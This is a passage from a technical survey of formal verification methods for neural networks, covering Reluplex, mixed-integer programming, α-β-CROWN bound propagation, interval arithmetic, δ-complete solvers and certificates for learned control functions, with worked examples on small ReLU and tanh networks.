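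Reluplex can find a solution by repairs alone. In one example from the paper, a network has an input v between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons with inputs v and −v, and its output is the sum of their outputs. The query is whether the network's output can be between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, and the equations then give v = 0.5. The second neuron now has input −0.5 and output 0, which is correct, so the search ends with a valid solution and no split.

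The query f(x) ≤ 0 has no solution, and repairs on it can cycle. At x = 0 and y = 0 the output is 0.25, which is too large. Raising y to 0.125 lowers the output to 0, but z is −1, so y should be 0. Setting y back to 0 returns the output to 0.25. The limit on repairs ends the cycle by forcing a split, and simplex then shows that neither of the two cases above has a solution.

Reluplex can avoid even this split by deriving bounds. Since f(x) = x − 2y + 0.25, the query implies 2y ≥ x + 0.25 ≥ 0.25, so y ≥ 0.125. An inactive neuron outputs 0, so this one must be active, and the active case is contradictory. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, derived bounds settled the rest. Reluplex also traces contradictions back to their cause. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, Reluplex undoes the sixth,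 seventh and eighth at once.

Reluplex terminates for three reasons. Known rules for choosing pivots guarantee that simplex ends, the limit on repairs prevents an endless cycle of repairs, and each split settles whether one neuron is active or inactive for the rest of that branch, so no branch contains more splits than there are neurons. This argument relies on exact arithmetic, but the implementation used floating-point numbers for speed.

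Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also combines simplex with case splits. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its rules for choosing a split. Marabou computes the sum of infeasibilities, which is the total amount by which current values violate the ReLU constraints, and splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on that sum. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

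### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose l and u are proven bounds on a neuron's input z, with l < 0 < u. A binary variable a, equal to 0 or 1, then encodes the neuron in four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality only repeats a bound that already holds.

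The solver first allows a to take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This relaxation is a linear program. Its minimum is never above the true minimum, because it permits everything the original problem permits. If every binary variable is 0 or 1 in the relaxation's solution, the two minima are equal. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, solves one problem with it set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats. It discards a branch if the constraints are contradictory or if the branch's lower bound is at least as large as the smallest output already found. With k binary variables there are at most 2ᵏ final branches, each a linear program, so the search terminates.

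The bounds l and u determine how much branching remains. For the second neuron of f, l = −1 and u = 1, so the last two inequalities are y ≤ a and y ≤ x − a. Adding them gives 2y ≤ x, so f(x) = x − 2y + 0.25 ≥ 0.25. The relaxation alone gives the exact minimum of f, and the same steps give the minimum 0 of g. If the only known bounds on z are l = −10 and u = 10, the two inequalities add up to 2y ≤ x + 9, and the relaxation proves only that f(x) ≥ −8.75. The encoding is still correct, but the solver has to branch.

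*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) therefore computes quick bounds for all neurons first, then computes slower, tighter ones only where they could still improve the encoding. If the bounds already determine a neuron's phase, that neuron needs no binary variable. Interval arithmetic gives the quick bounds. Solving two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound, gives tighter ones. *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) found that this often made the whole problem much faster to solve, on networks with at most two layers of 16 ReLUs. On larger networks the extra programs can take more time than they save, a trade-off that *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) investigates.

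Even with good bounds, the four inequalities can be looser than necessary for a neuron with many inputs. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), Anderson, Huchette and colleagues derived the tightest linear relaxation of a single such neuron, still with one binary variable. It needs exponentially many inequalities, but the solver can add only those that its current solution violates, and finding a violated one takes linear time. This made a leading solver about seven times faster on their smaller problems.

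### Branch and bound with bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every branch is slow, and linear-programming solvers make poor use of graphics processors. The verifier α-β-CROWN replaces most of that work with formulas that it can evaluate for many branches at once. As Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, set out, an unstable neuron with input bounds l and u satisfies two linear inequalities:

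y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

y ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper linear bound on a ReLU is the straight line between the two ends of its graph over the neuron's input range. Working backwards from the output, the verifier replaces each neuron's y with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of y's coefficient. The result is a linear function of the inputs that lies below the network's output everywhere in the region (or above it, for an upper bound on the output). To minimise a linear function over a box, the verifier sets each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each with a negative coefficient to its upper limit, so it doesn't need to search.

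The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. The second inequality gives the upper bound f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 1) + 0.25. With α = 0 or α = 1, the maximum of this bound on [0, 2] is 2.25. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and leave 1.25, the true maximum of f. The verifier finds good values of α by gradient-based optimisation.

Sometimes no α is good enough. Extend the region for f to [−1, 2]. Both neurons are now unstable, with inputs in [−1, 2] and [−2, 1], while the minimum of f is still 0.25 because f is constant for negative x. Bound propagation gives

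f(x) ≥ αx − (2/3)(x + 1) + 0.25.

The best choice, α = 2/3, gives a lower bound of about −0.417, so the sign of f remains undecided. The verifier then splits on the second neuron. When this neuron is inactive, y = 0 and f(x) ≥ 0.25, because the first neuron's output is never negative. When it is active, y = x − 1, and α = 1 gives f(x) ≥ 2.25 − x ≥ 0.25. This single split proves that the minimum of f is exactly 0.25.

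Each split adds a condition on the inputs, such as x ≥ 1, that plain bound propagation over a box ignores. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) includes this condition in the bound through a further parameter β ≥ 0. In the active case, f(x) = 2.25 − x, which has a maximum of 2.25 over the original region [0, 2]. Adding β(x − 1) gives an expression that is still a valid upper bound where x ≥ 1, because the added term is never negative there. With β = 1 the bound becomes 1.25, the exact maximum of this case. On the benchmarks of the time, the method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

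The complete verifier starts with a gradient-based attack, since finding a violating input would end the search at once. If the attack fails, the verifier computes bounds for the whole region and splits it only if the bounds do not settle the query. In the version by Li and colleagues, each round takes one subproblem, computes its bounds and discards it if the bounds prove the property. If they do not, the verifier evaluates the real network at the point where the linear bound is lowest. The search ends if that point violates the property; otherwise, the verifier splits the subproblem.

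Like the other two methods, this one terminates because the network has finitely many neurons. Once a branch has fixed them all, the network is linear there, and the best β gives the exact minimum of the branch's linear program. However, the verifier finds β numerically and may only get close to the best value. An error of a millionth doesn't matter for f, whose margin is 0.25, but a computed bound of −0.000001 for g would leave the query undecided with no neurons left to split. A fully exact verifier has to solve these last linear programs in rational arithmetic.

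It is also important that the splits are on neurons. Some verifiers repeatedly halve the input region instead, which can work well when there are few inputs but guarantees less. Take

2·ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(2x − 2/3),

which is zero for every x, and try to prove that it is nonnegative on [0, 1]. In any interval with 1/3 in its interior, both neurons are unstable and the linear lower bound is negative at x = 1/3. Halving [0, 1] never produces an endpoint at exactly 1/3, so one undecided interval always remains. Splitting on the neurons cuts the region at 1/3 itself, and both terms then cancel exactly on each side.

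### Choosing splits and learning from them

The order of splits can greatly change the size of the search. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares the common rules for choosing the next split. The simplest rule for inputs halves the longest side of the region, regardless of how the network behaves along it. Rules for neurons estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching, the default in α-β-CROWN, shortlists neurons by a score that is quick to compute, then computes actual bounds for those candidates.

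Li and colleagues argue that such rules can favour the wrong neuron because they average over a whole region. In their example, one neuron has input bounds −2 and 18, and another has bounds −4 and 4. Suppose the linear bound is lowest at a point where the first neuron's input is 8 and the second's is 0. The upper line exceeds the true ReLU by 1 at the first neuron and by 2 at the second, so splitting on the second neuron removes the larger error, even though its input range is much narrower.

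Davis and colleagues look further ahead by simulating two successive splits near the top of the search tree. In Marabou, they score a split by how many other neurons it fixes in each branch, a and b, using the formula ab/(a + b + 1). A split that fixes nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that fixes five in each scores about 2.3, because two moderately easier problems are better than one easy and one hard. When they combined this method with an established rule, Marabou solved 47 instead of 30 of the 235 queries in a benchmark about neuron activation patterns. On four sets of digit-recognition networks, the change was much smaller, ranging from one fewer query solved to nine more. In α-β-CROWN, queries that needed branching ran 15% to 24% faster on average, and only two more finished in time.

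Verifiers can also derive facts that hold throughout the search. On [−1, 2], for example, if the first neuron of f is inactive, then x ≤ 0, so the second neuron's input is at most −1 and that neuron is inactive too. With binary variables a₁ and a₂ for the two neurons' phases, this is the inequality a₂ ≤ a₁, which rules out one of the four phase combinations everywhere in the search tree. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) collect such implications before the search by fixing each unstable neuron in each phase and running a quick bound computation. If a phase is impossible, the neuron must be in the other one. If fixing a phase forces other neurons into particular phases, they record those implications. During the search, a fast solver for Boolean formulas checks each new branch against the collection before the verifier computes any bounds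 for it.

The same collection shortens the lemmas learned from contradictions. Marabou already analysed each contradiction to find a set of phases that cannot occur together. A phase that follows from the others in the set is redundant, and removing it lets the lemma rule out more branches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts learned in one query for related queries.

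Davis and Wu measured the largest gains in Marabou. With a limit of 20 minutes per query on the ACAS Xu benchmark, it proved 124 properties instead of 99, while timeouts fell from 40 to 15 and the number of counterexamples stayed at 24. On digit-recognition networks, proofs rose from 102 to 137. The lemmas help less when a counterexample exists, because the solver then only needs to find one branch that contains it, and a changed search order may reach that branch later. On a set of language-processing networks, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples. α-β-CROWN proved one to four more properties on each of four image benchmarks.

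### Computing the exact range

Minimising and maximising the output gives its exact range. Within one combination of phases, the output is linear and the permitted inputs form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, so the output reaches its minimum at a corner. Each corner is the solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so its coordinates and the output there are fractions. The exact minimum of the network is the smallest of the finitely many corner outputs across all combinations of phases.

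An integer-programming solver can minimise the network's output directly. A solver that only determines whether the output can fall below a given threshold can narrow down the minimum by bisection, though it may never reach the exact value. Katz and colleagues used bisection to place the robustness limit of one ACAS Xu network at a given input between 0.025 and 0.05. This limit is the largest change to the input that can never alter the network's advice.

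A small change makes this method exact. Whenever the solver returns an input, we minimise the output over all inputs with the same phases and use the result as the next threshold. Suppose the solver first returns x = 0.5, where f is 0.75 and the second neuron is inactive. The minimum over inputs with those phases is 0.25, at x = 0. The solver then finds no x with f(x) < 0.25, so 0.25 is the minimum of f. The loop always ends because each round permanently rules out at least one combination of phases.

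### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

The 2017 experiments on ACAS Xu showed that exact case analysis could handle networks that engineers intended to use. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Two of the four SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. The optimisation solver Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest, apparently whenever it had to branch. The comparison probably understates what integer programming can do, because the encoding used one very large constant in place of l and u, which weakens the relaxation, as the bounds of −10 and 10 did for f.

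The main experiment covered ten properties and 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. Proving that the "clear of conflict" score stays below its threshold took about 110 hours for 41 networks, or 2.7 hours each, and required 1.5 million splits. Checking that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is directly ahead and moving away took under five minutes per network. The slowest single proof took 50 hours. One timeout was on a property whose input region covered almost all the inputs the network could receive.

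The search was feasible because its chains of nested splits were short compared with the 300 neurons available to split on. For each property, the length of the deepest chain, averaged over the networks, was at most 69. Katz and colleagues also proved the problem NP-complete, so the worst case remains exponential.

Most of the counterexamples exposed a fault in the specification. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could receive the worst score even though the other aircraft was distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour was acceptable. The remaining counterexample took 11 hours to find and revealed a real defect: for one input, the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace.

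### Following the zero set of a barrier certificate

Some properties depend only on the points where a function is zero. For example, to leave the set where its barrier certificate h is nonnegative, a system must cross the boundary, where h is zero, so proving that it never leaves only requires checking its behaviour there. Ren and colleagues used this fact to develop an exact test for ReLU networks.

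Let v(x) be the velocity of the system at state x. On each linear region, h(x) = w·x + b for some vector w and number b, and w·v(x) is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Ren and colleagues proved that the system can never leave the set if and only if

w·v(x) ≥ 0 at every point of the zero set, in every valid linear region.

A region is valid if the zero set passes through its interior or covers one of its facets (flat sides). A region that the zero set touches only at a corner or an edge is not valid. This condition requires checking each region only once, whereas an earlier exact condition required checking every combination of regions that meet at a boundary point, up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions.

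As a one-dimensional example, f − 0.5 is nonnegative exactly on [0.25, 1.75], with slope 1 at the left end and −1 at the right. If the system moves with velocity 1 − x, its velocity is 0.75 at the left end and −0.75 at the right. The product of slope and velocity is then 0.75 at both ends, so the system stays inside the interval. If the velocity is 1 everywhere, the product at 1.75 is −1, and the system leaves there.

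The theorem assumes that the zero set of h is exactly the boundary of the set where h ≥ 0. The function g violates this assumption because it is zero for every negative x, and those points lie in the interior of the set where g ≥ 0.

To find the valid regions without listing all regions of the network, the algorithm walks along the zero set:

1. It takes one point where h is positive and one where h is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them, keeping the half whose ends have opposite signs.
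2. When the segment is very short, interval bounds around it settle the phases of most neurons. The algorithm tries both phases for the others until it finds a valid region.
3. For each facet of that region, a linear program determines whether the zero set meets the facet. If it does, the algorithm takes a point where they meet, lists the regions that contain this point and keeps the valid ones.
4. It repeats the third step from every new region, and stops when no new ones appear.

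The walk ends because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions. It finds all the valid ones if the zero set is connected, which Ren and colleagues assume. The assumption fails in the one-dimensional example, where the zero set is two separate points and a walk that starts at 0.25 never reaches 1.75. A ring-shaped safe set in two dimensions has the same problem. A positive verdict depends on this assumption because a missed region could contain a violation, but any violation the walk finds is genuine even if the assumption fails.

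The method for the remaining check depends on v. If v is linear, a linear program minimises w·v(x) on each piece of the zero set. If v is polynomial, an SMT solver for polynomial arithmetic can decide the condition exactly. For other systems, Ren and colleagues use the solver dReal, which allows a small numerical error. If dReal reports that there is no violation, none exists, but a violation it reports may not be real. For all the nonlinear systems in their experiments, they first searched for violations with an optimiser and then used dReal. The conditions on starting and unsafe states can also be checked using the zero set. If the starting states form a connected set that never meets the boundary, showing that one of them lies inside proves that they all do.

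They tested 24 certificates for systems with two to six state variables, verified 17 and refuted seven. The earlier method verified five of these certificates and gave no verdict on the rest, in some cases because it ran out of memory. The table shows some of the results. The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds.

| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Valid regions | Total time | Result |
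|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 48 | 3.9 | Verified |
| 2 | 96, 96 | 348 | 774 | Refuted |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 19,686 | Verified |
| 4 | 24, 24 | 11,522 | 22,571 | Refuted |
| 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 19,842 | Verified |
| 6 | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 31,113 | Refuted |

The number of state variables affected the running time more than the number of neurons did. The last network, with 24 neurons, took about 40 times as long as the two-variable network with 192. Nearly all of that time went into the walk, and checking the condition on all 7,728 regions took 13 of the 31,113 units.

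## Bounding smooth networks with interval arithmetic

A network with tanh or sigmoid activations has no linear regions, so a solver cannot reduce it to finitely many linear cases. Verifiers for smooth networks instead compute an enclosure, an interval that provably contains the network's range on a box of inputs. If the enclosure lies above zero, the network is positive on the whole box. If it contains zero, the verifier splits the box and repeats the test on each part. The method also works for ReLU networks, so f and g can serve as examples.

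### Interval operations and outward rounding

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a calculation with an interval, and every operation with one whose result contains all possible outcomes. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the rules that their verifier uses, including these:

| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
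| −[a, b] | [−b, −a] |
| λ·[a, b] | [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, otherwise [λb, λa] |
| [a, b]·[c, d] | From the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| σ([a, b]), with σ increasing | [σ(a), σ(b)] |

ReLU, tanh and sigmoid are all increasing, so the last rule covers them. To find the lower bound on a neuron's input, the verifier starts with the bias, then adds each positive weight times the lower limit of its input and each negative weight times the upper limit. Swapping the limits gives the upper bound. The verifier then applies the activation function to both bounds. For example, if a neuron computes tanh(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the argument of tanh lies in [−0.5, 2.5], so the output lies between about −0.4621 and 0.9866. Repeating this layer by layer takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

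A computer has to round these limits, and rounding to the nearest number could cut off part of the true range. Outward rounding avoids this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. To three decimals, the neuron's output interval becomes [−0.463, 0.987], which is slightly too wide but still contains the true range. PyRAT rounds outward only on ordinary processors, and its users can turn this off for speed. A verifier that does not round outward can return false proofs, as a later section explains.

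### Repeated halving on f and g

For x in [0, 2], the first neuron of f outputs a value in [0, 2]. The second has an input in [−1, 1] and an output in [0, 1], which the output weight turns into [−2, 0]. One pass therefore gives

[0, 2] + [−2, 0] + 0.25 = [−1.75, 2.25].

This enclosure contains the true range, [0.25, 1.25], but is too wide to settle the sign. Its lower end combines the first neuron's output at x = 0 with the second neuron's output at x = 2, but no single input produces both. This widening, called the dependency effect, occurs because x affects the result through two neurons, which interval arithmetic treats as independent. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the effect with x − x, which is always zero but evaluates to [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1].

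Splitting the region at 1 settles the left half. The second neuron outputs 0 there, so x enters only once and the enclosure is exactly [0.25, 1.25]. The right half gives [−0.75, 2.25], which is still undecided. On a piece [a, b] of the right half with width w = b − a, the lower bound is

a − 2(b − 1) + 0.25 = 2.25 − b − w.

The true minimum on that piece is 2.25 − b, so the bound is too low by exactly w. Halving whichever piece remains undecided leads to these five:

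| Piece | Lower bound for f | Lower bound for g |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.25 | 0 |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.25 | 0 |
| [1.5, 1.75] | 0.25 | 0 |
| [1.75, 1.875] | 0.25 | 0 |
| [1.875, 2] | 0.125 | −0.125 |

On the piece [1.75, 2], the lower bound for f is exactly 0, which does not prove that f is positive. One more halving, to pieces of width 1/8, completes the proof.

For g, every bound is 0.25 lower. The last piece always ends at 2 and has a lower bound of −w, which is negative for every width w. Halving therefore never proves that g is nonnegative, even though it is. The other zero of g, at x = 0, causes no trouble because the enclosure there is exact. But a program that widens every result slightly, even when no rounding is needed, would turn the lower bound of 0 there into a tiny negative number and fail at both ends.

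The same reasoning applies to any network whose enclosures are too wide by at most K·w on pieces of width w, for some constant K. If the network's minimum m is positive, every piece narrower than m/K has a positive lower bound, so subdivision ends with a proof. If the minimum is negative, small enough pieces around the point where it occurs have enclosures entirely below zero, so subdivision ends by finding a violation. If the minimum is zero, subdivision can run forever.

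The tanh network d(x) = 2·tanh(x/2) − tanh(x), from the discussion of exact zeros, shows both outcomes. On [1, 2], one interval evaluation gives about [−0.040, 0.762], while the true range is about [0.163, 0.559]. Splitting at 1.5 gives lower bounds of about 0.019 and 0.306, which prove that d is positive on [1, 2]. But on a piece [0, w], the lower bound is −tanh(w), which is negative for every w > 0.

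### Reducing the dependency effect

Narrower pieces are one way to tighten an enclosure. Another is to keep track of how intermediate values depend on the inputs. For example, a verifier can store each neuron's output as a linear expression, so that x − x cancels to zero. Nonlinear activations then need a linear approximation with a bounded error. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, replace the output of an unstable ReLU neuron, with input z between l and u, by

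λz + e, where λ = u/(u − l) and e is a new variable between 0 and λ|l|.

For the second neuron of f on [0, 2], l = −1 and u = 1, so its output becomes (x − 1)/2 + e, with e in [0, 0.5]. Then

f(x) = x − 2·((x − 1)/2 + e) + 0.25 = 1.25 − 2e.

The terms in x cancel and leave [0.25, 1.25], the exact range. The same calculation gives [0, 1] for g, so a single pass proves that g ≥ 0, which no number of halvings could do. This works because the zeros of g are at x = 0 and x = 2. These correspond to the ends of the neuron's input range, the only points where the upper line of the approximation touches the ReLU. A zero anywhere else would usually leave a gap between the computed bound and the true minimum.

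Szász and Bánhelyi compared plain interval arithmetic with linear expressions on six ReLU networks, using input intervals of width 0.02. The output intervals averaged 210 in width with plain interval arithmetic and 0.41 with linear expressions. For the largest network, which has four layers of 1,024 neurons, linear expressions reduced the width from about 1,089 to 1.2 and increased the time on an ordinary processor from 0.058 to 0.092 seconds. PyRAT offers a related representation, the zonotope, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1.

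Smooth activations also have linear bounds. For positive inputs, tanh curves downwards, so any tangent lies above it and the straight line between two points on its graph lies below it between those points. On [1, 2], bounding 2·tanh(x/2) from below by the line between its endpoints and tanh(x) from above by its tangent at 1.5 gives a lower bound of about 0.109 for d. This proves in one pass that d is positive, without splitting the interval. The verifier α-β-CROWN uses such linear bounds, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to apply it to learned Lyapunov functions.

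**Mean-value forms** use the derivative instead. If F is differentiable on [a, b], then for each x there is a point ξ between a and x with

F(x) = F(a) + F′(ξ)·(x − a).

An enclosure of F′ on an interval of width w gives an enclosure of F whose excess width shrinks in proportion to w² instead of w, provided that the enclosure of F′ also tightens as w shrinks. For d, the derivative is tanh²(x) − tanh²(x/2). On an interval [a, 2a] with a > 0, interval arithmetic gives this a lower bound of tanh²(a) − tanh²(a) = 0. So d does not decrease on the interval, and its minimum there is d(a), which is positive. Seven such intervals cover the range from 0.01 to 1.28. Plain interval arithmetic would need about 20,000 pieces, because d(x) is close to x³/4 near zero and a piece that starts at a small a has to be narrower than about a³/4.

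*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar et al., 2020) applies the mean value theorem to a barrier function for a car that must avoid an obstacle. Its CertifyMin routine evaluates a function on a grid and compares each value with the size of the gradient times the grid spacing. If a value is too small to rule out a zero nearby, the routine makes the grid ten times finer. Like halving, this method has no stopping rule for a function that touches zero. The printed algorithm also has a gap, because it takes the gradient at the grid point, whereas the theorem requires a bound over the whole cell. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, the algorithm would accept 0.5 + cos(20πx) as positive, because the value is 1.5 and the slope is zero at every grid point. But at x = 0.05 the function equals −0.5. An interval enclosure of the gradient over each cell would close this gap.

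**Taylor models** extend the idea to higher derivatives by representing a function on a box as a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Matching terms then cancel to a higher order. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* also bounds second and third derivatives for its branch and bound, and notes that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains.

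Taylor's theorem also proves that d is nonnegative just to the right of its zero at x = 0. Since d and its first two derivatives are exactly 0 there, d(x) = d‴(ξ)·x³/6 for some ξ between 0 and x. Interval arithmetic shows that d‴ is at least 1.4 on [0, 0.1], so d(x) ≥ 1.4x³/6 ≥ 0 on that interval. The factor x³ is essential because it makes the lower bound exactly 0 at x = 0. An ordinary Taylor model's remainder interval keeps the same width as x approaches 0, so its lower bound at 0 would still be slightly negative. The proof also relies on knowing exactly where the zero is.

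### Adding a tolerance: dReal and δ-complete procedures

Changing the query slightly guarantees that the search ends. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, begin by turning every condition into an equation over bounded variables. For example, F(x) ≤ 0 becomes F(x) + v = 0, where v is a new variable that cannot be negative. They then choose a tolerance δ > 0 and weaken each equation E = 0 to |E| ≤ δ. The query "does some x have F(x) ≤ 0?" thus weakens to "does some x have F(x) ≤ δ?". A δ-complete procedure always ends with one of two answers:

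- **unsat**: the original query has no solution. The property holds for every input in the region, without any tolerance.
- **δ-sat**: the weakened query has a solution. The original query may or may not have one.

If both statements are true, the procedure may return either answer. For f and δ = 0.01, the only correct answer is "unsat", because the minimum of f is 0.25. For g and the query g(x) < 0, both answers are correct for every δ, because g touches zero but never goes below it. A solver based on plain intervals will return "δ-sat", because it can never rule out the last piece, so the search ends without settling whether g(x) < 0 has a solution.

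A δ-complete procedure is therefore not exact in the sense defined earlier, although its "unsat" answers prove the original property. Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is also useful, since a system that a tiny disturbance could make unsafe hardly counts as safe. This argument is reasonable for a physical safety margin but less convincing for a Lyapunov function, which has to be zero at the resting state.

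The tolerance works because the procedure never has to decide whether a real number is exactly zero. Suppose the query asks whether F has a zero in a box. Gao and colleagues prove termination as follows:

1. Find a distance so small that moving an input by less than it changes F by less than δ/4.
2. Cover the box with a finite grid, so that every input is within that distance of a grid point.
3. Compute F at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
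4. If some computed value has size below δ/2, return "δ-sat". The true value there has size below 5δ/8, so it satisfies the weakened equation.
5. Otherwise return "unsat". The true values at the grid points have size at least 3δ/8, so F has size at least δ/8 everywhere in the box and has no zero.

For d on [0, 2] with δ = 0.001, about 8,000 grid points are enough, since the slope of d never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The argument requires only that a program can compute the functions involved to any accuracy on a bounded box, so the result does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture. It covers networks of any depth that use the exponential function, tanh, sigmoid or sine.

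Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) show in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that the general problem stays undecidable if either the tolerance or the bounded box is missing. They contrast their approach with quasi-decidability, studied by Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, in which an algorithm answers the original question but may run forever if a small perturbation would change the answer. Repeated halving behaves this way on g.

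Checking a full grid would be slow, so the solver dReal, which Gao and Clarke published with Soonho Kong in 2013, uses branch and prune, a method that repeatedly removes parts of a box that interval arithmetic shows to contain no solution. For example, take the equation x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is in [2, 4], x − y² lies in [−15, −2], which excludes zero, so the solver can shrink the range of y to [0, 2]. When it can remove nothing more, it splits the box. It returns "unsat" if no boxes are left, and "δ-sat" if a remaining box is smaller than a preset size. A separate solver handles any "and" and "or" in the query.

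Gao and colleagues prove that this method is δ-complete, for a suitable preset size, if and only if its pruning step never enlarges a box, never discards a solution, and never keeps a box whose enclosure excludes zero.

### The impossibility theorem for three data points

Subdivision takes time, so verifiers for large networks often use a single interval pass, and some developers train networks to suit that check. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on this approach. Suppose a network must be positive within distance r of 0 and negative within distance r of −2 and 2, for every r < 1. Some ReLU networks do this, but there is none, of any size or shape, for which a single interval pass can confirm it for every r < 1.

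For example, the network t(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has the right sign everywhere, and a single pass confirms this around the two outer points. Around the middle point, both neurons have outputs in [0, r], so the pass gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, while the true minimum is 1 − r. When 0.5 ≤ r < 1, the network is therefore positive on [−r, r], but a single pass cannot prove it.

The proof starts from the fact that a continuous network with the required signs must be zero at −1 and 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network takes the same value at two inputs, the enclosure for some smaller interval strictly between them also contains that value. So some interval inside (−1, 1) has an enclosure containing 0. That interval lies within [−r, r] for some r < 1, so the check fails for that r.

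Addition makes the enclosures too wide. At x = 1 and x = −1, t's two neurons output (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each pair sums to 1. Interval arithmetic keeps only the ranges of the two outputs, so it also allows the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1 as well. The enclosure for [−0.5, 0.5] already includes this pair, so it contains zero. Mirman and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole networks, one elementary operation at a time.

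By the theorem, every network fails for some r, but that r depends on the network. For any fixed r < 1, a suitable network exists, because Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed earlier that ReLU networks can approximate continuous functions with nearly exact enclosures. Their result requires more than one hidden layer. No network with one hidden layer passes the check at a fixed distance α between 0 and 1 if its value must alternate between 1 and −1 at ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points spaced 2 apart. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough.

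The theorem also does not apply once a verifier can subdivide the interval. Splitting [−r, r] at 0 makes both enclosures of t exact, so one split proves the claim for every r < 1. More generally, a network with the required signs has a positive minimum on [−r, r] for each r < 1, so finitely many pieces suffice. The number of pieces may grow without limit as r approaches 1, because the minimum approaches zero. At r = 1 the minimum is zero, as it is for g.

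According to Mirman and colleagues, the theorem also holds for any bounded increasing activation, including tanh and sigmoid, but not for non-monotone activations such as the absolute value. If a single neuron computes |x|, interval arithmetic encloses 1 − |x| exactly. They offer their results as an explanation for a gap in image recognition. On the CIFAR-10 images, the best networks provably resisted small changes on about 60% of inputs, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The results can explain only part of this gap, because the three-point theorem concerns regions that almost touch, and the stronger result, for regions further apart, covers only one hidden layer.

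### Learned certificates for control systems

These methods work well for small smooth networks that certify the behaviour of a control system. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) used interval arithmetic to check learned contraction metrics. A contraction metric is a measure of distance, which may vary by state, under which nearby trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. Proving that a function is such a metric requires proving a sign property, namely that the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is not positive at any state in the region. The matrix combines the metric, its derivatives and the system's equations.

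Preciado's test system has two state variables, which change at the rates −x₁ and −x₂ + x₁². The region is the square [−2, 2]², and the metric comes from a network with one hidden layer of six tanh units. The check evaluates the largest eigenvalue, scaled by the size of the metric, on a grid of 8,001 by 8,001 points, or about 64 million. Interval arithmetic also bounds how fast this quantity can change between grid points. For one certified network, the numbers were:

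| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest distance from any state to a grid point | 0.00035 |
| Largest possible change per unit of distance | about 54 |
| Largest possible rise between grid points | 0.0191 |
| Largest value on the grid | at most −0.0281 |
| Certified bound on the whole square | at most −0.00908 |

Of 20 training runs, 13 produced a metric that passed, and only one of those also passed on a coarser grid of 2,001 by 2,001 points. The number of points per axis that guarantees success is inversely proportional to the true margin, and Preciado notes that the argument gives no finite number when the margin is zero. A short calculation proves that, for this system, the constant matrix with 12 and 1 on its diagonal is a contraction metric at the same rate. The experiment therefore demonstrates the checking method but does not show that a neural network is needed.

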